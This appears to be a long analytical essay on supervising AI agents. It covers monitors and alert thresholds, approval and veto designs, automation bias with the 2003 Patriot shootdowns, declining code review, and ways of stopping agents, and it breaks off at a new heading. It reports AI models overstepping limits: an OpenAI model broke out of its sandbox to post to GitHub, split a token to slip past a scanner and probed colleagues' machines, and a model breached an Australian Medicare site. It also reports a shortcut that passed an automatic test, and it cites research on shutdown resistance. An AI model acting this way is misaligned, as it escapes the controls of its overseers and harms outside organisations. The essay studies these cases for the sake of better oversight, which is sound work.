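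In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log wrongly recorded three items going into the cart. The browser showed two, but the participant believed the log.

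In the second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible series of steps even when the agent carried one of them out badly. But the researchers used three different tasks for each format, so some of the difference may come from some tasks being easier. Participants also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the other formats.

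The third study was better controlled. Twelve new people each checked four answers with a copy of the original interface and four with a new one built around the specification. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73 percent of answers correctly with the original interface and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. With the new one, they rejected wrong answers faster (in 230 seconds instead of 271). They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

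The samples are small. The 95 percent confidence intervals for accuracy and time both include no effect, and the interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes it (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). This evidence is too weak to conclude that better displays make people overconfident. It is more worrying that people missed nearly half the errors when checking was their only job and they had about five minutes for each answer. At that pace, checking one answer from each of 64 agents would take more than five hours.

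The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the trace even where it was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. A tick would be more useful if it depended on one of the independent checks in the table.

The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. Participants liked it, and some used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, for instance, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants discovered this.

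### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

In fieldwork published in July 2026, Passi and Singh studied a computational biology lab that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it.

Their example of auditing shows why a correct answer isn't always enough. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked. On another set of flies, the same method could have produced a badly wrong answer.

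This complicates the lesson of the trace study, where attention to the process made people too trusting. One way to reconcile the two findings is to turn the important parts of the method into requirements. If the output must include a separate average for every fly, a program can check that the averages are there and that they differ.

Reading everything the agents write is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

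The lab's lead researcher monitored the agents' work with a simple graph of a walking fly's leg positions. The left and right legs alternate, so their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they didn't, he could see at a glance that something earlier in the analysis was wrong. The graph doesn't reveal every error, though. One programming language the lab uses counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

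Passi and Singh present this as real-time monitoring, but the team did not watch its agents continuously and generally examined runs afterwards. The case shows what a good warning sign looks like, but not whether a person could spot it while the agent was still working.

The argument over steering was about how much of the method to write into the prompt. A short prompt exposes the agent's assumptions but leaves more room for error, while someone writing a long one may do the difficult thinking for the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Supervisors also have a reason to prefer some detail, because they can check a run only against a method that someone has specified. All this comes from fieldwork on a few cases in one lab, which can't establish how common such failures are.

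### Monitors that choose what a person sees

Foster describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing older systems centered on commands. An automated monitor does some of this allocation by reading what the agents are doing and alerting a person to sessions that look wrong.

A monitor can read single commands, everything an agent has done so far, the user's instructions, or the model's written reasoning. Its designer has to decide which of these it reads and what triggers an alert. A fixed rule might trigger one when an agent spends more than $50 or connects to an unlisted address. Such rules cost little to run and are predictable, but they miss any problem nobody thought to list. A second language model can instead score each session for signs of trouble and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. It may recognise new problems, but its mistakes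 are harder to predict, and it may be reading text written by the agent being monitored.

Lowering the threshold catches more real problems and also produces more false alarms. How many of the alerts are real depends heavily on how rare the problems are. Let *p* be the share of sessions that go wrong, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of normal sessions that it flags by mistake. Then:

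share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agent sessions a day and 1 percent of them, or 20, go wrong. A monitor catches 90 percent of these failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sessions that go well. It raises 18 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only 15 percent of its alerts are real. Investigating all 117 alerts at ten minutes each would take almost 20 hours.

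With a higher threshold, the monitor might catch 70 percent of the problems and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of normal sessions. The company would get 24 alerts a day, 14 of them real, and could deal with them in four hours. But it would miss six bad sessions a day instead of two. That could be acceptable if the worst outcome is a badly formatted report, but not if the agents can delete customers' records. The company could use a low threshold for agents with dangerous permissions and a high one for the others.

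As agents improve, each alert becomes less likely to be real. If only one session in 1,000 went wrong, the original monitor would still raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2 percent of its alerts would be real. People who investigate dozens of false alarms for each real problem soon stop looking carefully, much as they do when they get too many approval requests.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody investigates a session without an alert. In the original example, two of the 1,883 sessions that raised no alert were bad, and a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of them. A company would learn more by testing the monitor on sessions already known to have gone wrong.

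### How OpenAI restored a model it had paused

OpenAI did something similar with the model that produced its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) explains that the company designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

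In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on posting the results.

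In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A monitor that examined one command at a time could have passed every step. The model openly stated in its comments and reasoning that it was getting round the scanner. Such admissions are useful evidence, but an agent that makes none may still be evading controls.

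OpenAI's new monitor reads the model's whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that it is evading a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, so the agent isn't working while the user examines what happened. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of the model's actions.

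To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, but gives no figures. The replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. They also tested the monitor on the kind of failures that had inspired it, which are easier to recognise than new ones.

OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the severity rating seems a little too low. In another case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

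After restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. That is encouraging, but the company would be relying partly on the monitor to detect any. It deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions. Outsiders can't work out how many of the monitor's alerts are real, or how much of users' time they take, without its rates of false alarms and misses.

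### Eighty-three days at Services Australia

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a Medicare statistics website during internal training and evaluation. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare, runs the site. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was doing ordinary research into how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was running without the full safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

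Emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November show the delays fairly exactly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the model gained access early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days. The total is 83 days, or 84 if counted from 18 June, the date used in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

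OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the victim, and the two delays call for different remedies. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of evaluation and training runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. The evidence had been in its logs, but nobody had looked at that part of them. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Better monitoring could shorten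 the first delay. During the second, OpenAI already knew about the breach, so it needed a deadline for telling the victim and the name of someone to call. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

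The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI said in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company still reports no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records.

Even in hindsight, it can be hard to decide what should have triggered an alert. The same review found that OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the system's information the agents should have been able to reach, because that depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system. A monitor that reads only the agents' requests does not have access to those policies.

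The Medicare breach had a clearer warning sign. Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to Services Australia. A monitor that paused a session after a failed attempt to bypass access controls might have stopped the agent before it reached Medicare.

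## Approving actions before they happen

Even a quick monitor would have reacted only after the Medicare agent had tried to get past another agency's access controls. An approval step comes earlier, after a machine has chosen an action but before it carries it out. Designers can arrange this step in three main ways, which differ most when the supervisor is busy or looking at another screen.

### What happens if nobody answers

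| Arrangement | What the machine does once it has chosen an action | If the person does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Describes the action, stops, and acts only after a yes | The machine keeps waiting |
| Veto (management by exception) | Announces the action, starts a countdown, and acts when the time is up | The action goes ahead |
| Preset limits | Checks the action against limits the person set earlier | Inside the limits, the action goes ahead without a question; outside them, software refuses it or asks for consent |

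Suppose an online shop's agent decides to refund a customer $80 while the manager is at lunch. If the agent needs her consent, the customer waits until she returns. If she has ten minutes to veto the refund, the customer gets the money when that time runs out, even if the refund is a mistake. If she has allowed refunds of up to $100, the customer gets the money at once and the manager can read about it later. Veto periods can be much shorter, such as the 30 seconds in Cummings and Mitchell's 2008 experiment.

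Whether a veto or consent is better for unanswered requests depends on whether wrong actions or delays cost more on average. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm from a wrong action, and *D* the cost of delaying a right one. If nobody answers, the average loss is *pH* with a veto and (1 − *p*)*D* with consent. Suppose 2 percent of refunds are wrong and each wrong one loses $80, while delaying a genuine refund costs $5 in goodwill. The average loss per refund is $1.60 with a veto and $4.90 with consent, so the veto is better. Now suppose the agent wants to delete an old database, with a 2 percent chance that this is a $50,000 mistake, and waiting costs $10 in storage. The average loss is then $1,000 with a veto and $9.80 with consent.

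### Automation bias

Consent and veto both depend on the person checking the proposal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it, even when there is evidence against it. The habit is easy to acquire because a good machine is usually right. If 98 of every 100 proposals are sound, someone who approves all of them without reading them will be right 98 percent of the time and save a lot of effort.

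Trusting the machine too much does more damage when the person has only a veto, because a bad action can go through if they do nothing. Someone who has to consent must at least press a button, which gives them a chance to notice something odd.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that uses radar to track objects in the sky and software to classify them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people.

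The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

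Formally, this was consent, because the crew launched the missile. In practice it was closer to a veto, since the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew could have refused, but had very little information that gave them a reason to. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, covering missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

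The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew believed waiting might get them killed. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

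On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18. More people were involved in this decision, but operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command centre ordered the targeted battery to launch status, and two interceptors followed. A second opinion adds little if it rests on the same wrong classification. A company that asks two managers to approve an agent's action should therefore check that they aren't both relying on the agent's own summary.

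The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days it examined, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The protocol was wrong for these conditions, because with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to produce a false alarm eventually. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, which is a good reason not to require slow, careful consent in every situation.

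Giving operators more control would not be enough if they had lost the skill to use it well. In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of their situation-awareness skills had weakened. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, has argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

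### One request every six seconds

Many AI agents request consent through a *permission prompt*, a message that shows a proposed command with buttons to allow or refuse it. *Approval fatigue* happens when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Suppose one person supervises 50 agents, and each would make 12 requests for approval an hour if it never had to wait. That makes 600 requests an hour, or one every 6 seconds. If she needs 30 seconds to understand a request, she can answer only 120 an hour, so at any given moment 10 agents are working and 40 are waiting for her. To keep up with all 50, the company would need five people answering without a break, or eight if each should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time.

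A veto would keep the agents working but leave most of their actions unchecked. With a 30-second veto period, five countdowns would be running at any moment and she would have time to examine only one, so four out of five actions would go ahead unread. If she instead set limits that covered 99 percent of the requests, she would get six requests an hour and could spend several minutes on each.

### How often people approve, interrupt and miss

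Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

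Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", software that decides whether each action can go ahead without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 percent. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped to 89.6 percent, but users would still have had to answer all those prompts.

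The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's database. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison and doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. But the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the artificial setting, which was the same at the beginning and the end.

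Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. If a fleet made 4,800 requests in an eight-hour day and one in 1,000 was dangerous, auto mode at that rate would let through roughly one dangerous action every two days. A tired reviewer who caught 5 percent of the dangerous actions would let through between four and five a day.

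Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. The mode is largely a set of preset limits that block irreversible or destructive actions and actions aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for consent. Many users had already abandoned prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, which is much worse than a well-designed limit.

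Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

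Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how well people watch. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and someone who has turned off approval prompts has fewer ways to correct the agent without interrupting it.

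Outside Claude Code, people seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check. Among actions that other companies' software took using Anthropic's models, 87 percent of those in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent of those in highly complex tasks. Claude estimated these figures and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so they are upper bounds.

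### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that someone has to judge a flexible agent's actions while it works, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. That person has to pursue their own goal and follow a long plan while deciding whether each action is safe. Under this load people fall back on quick, habitual judgements, and usually nothing bad happens. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the skill needed to recognise a serious error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, and the Army's briefing on Patriot officers gives a good example.

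Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals as evidence of good work when they train the next model, a complication that Bainbridge's factory operators did not face. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight worse.

Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention declines within a session, but the evidence for other parts of the argument is weaker. The loss of skill over months is well known in other automated work, but the paper's evidence on AI comes largely from other settings, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which counts somewhat against the idea that people simply disengage over time, although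 their skill could still be declining.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising an action while an agent's plan is still running is different from judging a page returned by a search engine. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since people rarely read them closely and may trust an agent more because of them.

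Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies, including having supervisors record their own decision before they see the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and making sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. They don't test whether such measures work together for a person supervising dozens of agents. A company could also plant known errors among the requests and see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did this to its testers, and it measures attention much better than an approval rate can. But it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors instead of real ones.

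### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers had an approval step long before AI agents. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI accounted for only part of this increase, and the main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46.

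The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

If the shares and the total have the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

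Despite this, the company still accepted 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would probably have reversed more of the unread code if it had been full of obvious faults.

The merge and reversal rates can't show that the remaining review was good, or that the lost review was unnecessary. The merge rate measures the review process's own decisions, so it could stay high if review became more lenient, even as quality fell. A change is reversed only after someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix, so the reversal rate misses security holes that nobody has found and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Human review may also have caught few serious faults in the first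 place, since about half of all pull requests were approved without comment both before and after. Planting faults in a sample of pull requests would help distinguish these possibilities.

Other studies find similarly little review, but they measure it differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that the human review rate for developers running agent fleets fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. In a fixed set of active projects, it fell only to about 40 percent, so part of the larger decline came from changes in the set of projects counted. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the merged open-source pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no outside review or comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular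 projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without recording it.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did, which the paper interprets as a sign that reviewers are more engaged. At He and colleagues' company, too, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones. But agents also write review comments, including 72 percent of those studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*.

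### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

If people can examine only a few requests carefully, a company has to choose which ones. It can sort actions by *reversibility* (whether it can undo them), *reach* (how many people or systems they affect) and *cost* (how much a mistake would lose). The shop might sort its agents' actions like this:

| Proposed action | Reversible? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Arrangement |
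|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private copy of the code | Yes, in seconds | One agent's work | Almost nothing | Act freely |
| Refund $80 | Often not | One customer | $80 | Act freely up to a daily total |
| Publish a new search page | Yes, in minutes | All customers | Some lost sales | Act after a ten-minute veto period |
| Email 40,000 customers | No | 40,000 people | Complaints and lost trust | Wait for consent |
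| Give itself full administrator access | Only partly | Every system | Potentially the whole business | Refuse |

The worst of the three ratings should decide the arrangement, because an average can hide a serious problem. For example, an email to 40,000 people costs almost nothing to send, but nobody can recall it. The ratings also depend on the circumstances. Publishing the search page is reversible only if someone has kept the old version and tested that the shop can restore it.

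Some products already do part of this sorting. The web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied asks for approval before irreversible actions. Anthropic's classifier checks whether an agent is about to send code to a public or a private destination, since the same command can be routine if the destination is private but a leak if it is public. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

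Sorting could greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. If the same share applied to the 600 requests an hour, the supervisor would get about five, and spending five minutes on each would take her less than half the hour. The real share would probably be higher, because agents don't ask permission for every trivial action, and some reversible actions also need approval. But she could handle several times as many requests before she had to skim them again.

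She could also approve larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently engage with plans. The company would still have to check that the agent kept to the plan.

### Harm from a series of harmless-looking steps

The strongest objection to sorting is that a series of steps may cause harm even if no single step looks dangerous. Suppose one of the shop's agents exports a list of customers to study their buying habits and saves it in a folder that staff share. The next day, another agent makes the folder public so that a contractor can download a logo. Each step is reversible and has an innocent purpose, so a check of the current step alone might pass both, even though together they publish the customers' details. Anthropic's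 0.8 percent figure has the same weakness, because the company rated each action in isolation and could not reconstruct the sequences.

This is a serious objection to judging actions one at a time, but it applies just as much to asking a person about every step. The supervisor of 50 agents would see the export and the change to the folder a day apart, with thousands of other requests in between.

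A program can catch some harmful sequences of actions by keeping a running total. An agent that makes 300 wrong refunds of $80 loses $24,000 without exceeding a limit of $100 per refund. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after 25 refunds. The whole fleet has to share that daily limit.

Information is harder to count, but software can label it. If the exported list carried a "customer data" label that followed it into every copy and folder, making the folder public would trigger a request for consent. The request should show that the folder now contains customer data, because "make folder public?" would look as harmless to the manager as it did to the agent. These labels tend to spread as agents combine files, and if nearly everything ends up labelled, the manager will again get a request every few seconds.

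A company can also require approval just before work leaves its control, such as before an agent publishes a file or pays a supplier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together, which makes related steps easier to judge. Monitors that read whole sequences of actions can look for patterns that the people who set the limits did not anticipate.

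None of these would reliably catch harm that builds up without a decisive step. If each of 1,000 changes by agents makes a program slightly harder to understand, no single change crosses a limit or deserves a refusal, and the company may notice only when its programmers can no longer repair the program themselves. To find this damage in time, someone has to read part of the code regularly, even when no agent has asked for approval.

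## Stopping agents, and what they do when contact is lost

A supervisor who lets agents act without approving every step needs a way to stop them. Stopping can mean several things, and each leaves the machine and its surroundings in a different condition. An air force must also decide before take-off what an aircraft should do if no order can reach it, and a company must do the same for its AI agents.

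### Redirecting, pausing, recalling and terminating

*Redirecting* a machine means giving it a different task while it keeps working. *Pausing* it means stopping its work so that it can continue later. *Recalling* it means having it give up the task and return in an orderly way. *Terminating* it means ending its activity at once, whatever state the work is in.

| Order | A drone | An AI agent | What remains |
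|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Flies to another area | Leaves the search page and starts on the help page | A half-done first task, and old instructions in the agent's memory |
| Pause | Hovers or circles | Sends no more requests but keeps its memory and permissions | A drone that is using up fuel, or an agent whose information is going out of date |
| Recall | Flies home and lands | Finishes or reverses its current step, reports, and gives up its credentials | A usable machine and a list of unfinished work |
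| Terminate | Cuts its engine or dives into an empty spot | Its program ends immediately | Wreckage, or half-changed files with no agent left to explain them |

A jet has to keep flying while it waits, so it can wait only as long as its fuel lasts. A paused agent can wait for days using almost no resources, but conditions change in the meantime. Suppose an online shop's agent reads on Friday that 12 lamps are in stock, and its manager pauses it until Monday, when only 3 are left. Unless the agent checks the stock again, it may sell 9 lamps that the shop doesn't have.

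A recall works only if the machine still functions and follows orders. It suits an agent that has misunderstood its task, because the agent can tidy up before it stops. It is a poor choice for an agent that seems to be evading controls, because it gives the agent more time to act. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that some models acted to avoid being stopped in tests. An agent should therefore be unable to change the mechanism that terminates it.

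### How much time there is to intervene

A stop helps only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. Before then, someone has to notice the problem, work out what is happening, decide what to do and get the command to the machine.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response-time targets for its own training runs. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep going for an hour, and one that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. The default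 is still sensible, because the teams pause the activity when in doubt and don't have to prove that the agent is misbehaving.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why people need more time to intervene than designers may expect. The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices, partly in response to the Pentagon's June launch of Agent Network, a programme that will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In the research it cites on remote supervision, the time available to intervene was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well a person took over, and it often mattered more than experience alone. People who only monitor a system detect its failures later than people doing the work themselves, and they then have to reconstruct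 what the system was doing before they can act. More automation usually improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

In one scenario, a system keeps reassigning tasks as military units change status. The number of assignments each officer has to watch depends on how fast the system produces them, regardless of how many officers are on duty. Officers therefore have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. Delegation between agents leaves them even less time, because it speeds up the work and a failure reaches the commander's picture of the battle sooner.

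Richard and colleagues identify supervision as one of four areas where agents undermine established testing methods, but they don't assess ways of testing it, which would require experiments with people. A company could run a basic test by planting a harmless fault at an unannounced time and recording how long it takes for every affected agent to stop. It could also give itself more time to intervene by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. If the shop holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, its manager can cancel a bad one after the agent has finished writing it.

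### What an aircraft does when its link fails

A drone's software starts a timer when regular messages from its controller stop arriving. Most interruptions are short, for example when the aircraft banks and its own wing blocks the antenna, so an immediate response would send drones home for no reason. But a jet flying at 200 metres a second covers 12 kilometres for every minute it waits.

When the time runs out, the drone follows a plan its crew stored in advance. It may climb to improve its chances of regaining the signal, or fly to an agreed point and circle. It may return to base and land, continue its mission, or end the flight by crashing in an empty area. In the United States, the aircraft can also set its transponder, the device that identifies it on radar, to code 7400, so that air traffic controllers know it has lost its link and can keep other aircraft clear.

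Holding makes sense if the signal is likely to return, and going home makes sense if the aircraft has enough fuel and a clear route. Ending the flight may be the least harmful choice if the aircraft could otherwise reach a town or another country. The crew has to keep updating the plan during the flight, since a route home that was clear at take-off may have a thunderstorm on it two hours later.

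Returning home is a poor rule in a war, because an enemy could send a whole force home by jamming its radios. DARPA developed software for this problem in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona that DARPA described in 2018, a human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. The drones then searched for targets and carried out simulated attacks with communications and satellite navigation denied. Some of the targets were not in the original plan.

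In the final demonstration, which DARPA described in 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft while testers introduced simulated threats and cut communications. Previously, a drone that lost contact would revert to its last programmed mission. The Tigersharks could instead share what they found and divide the remaining work among themselves. This is good evidence that a group can adapt without live direction, but DARPA's announcements gave no failure rates, and simulated defences may be easier to handle than an enemy who studies the software.

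When drones continue like this, the supervisor cannot intervene, and the only human judgement guiding them is what people put into the plan. The limits therefore matter more than they do in ordinary flight. For example, the original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if they lost contact, attacked only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen.

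### Two aircraft that flew on

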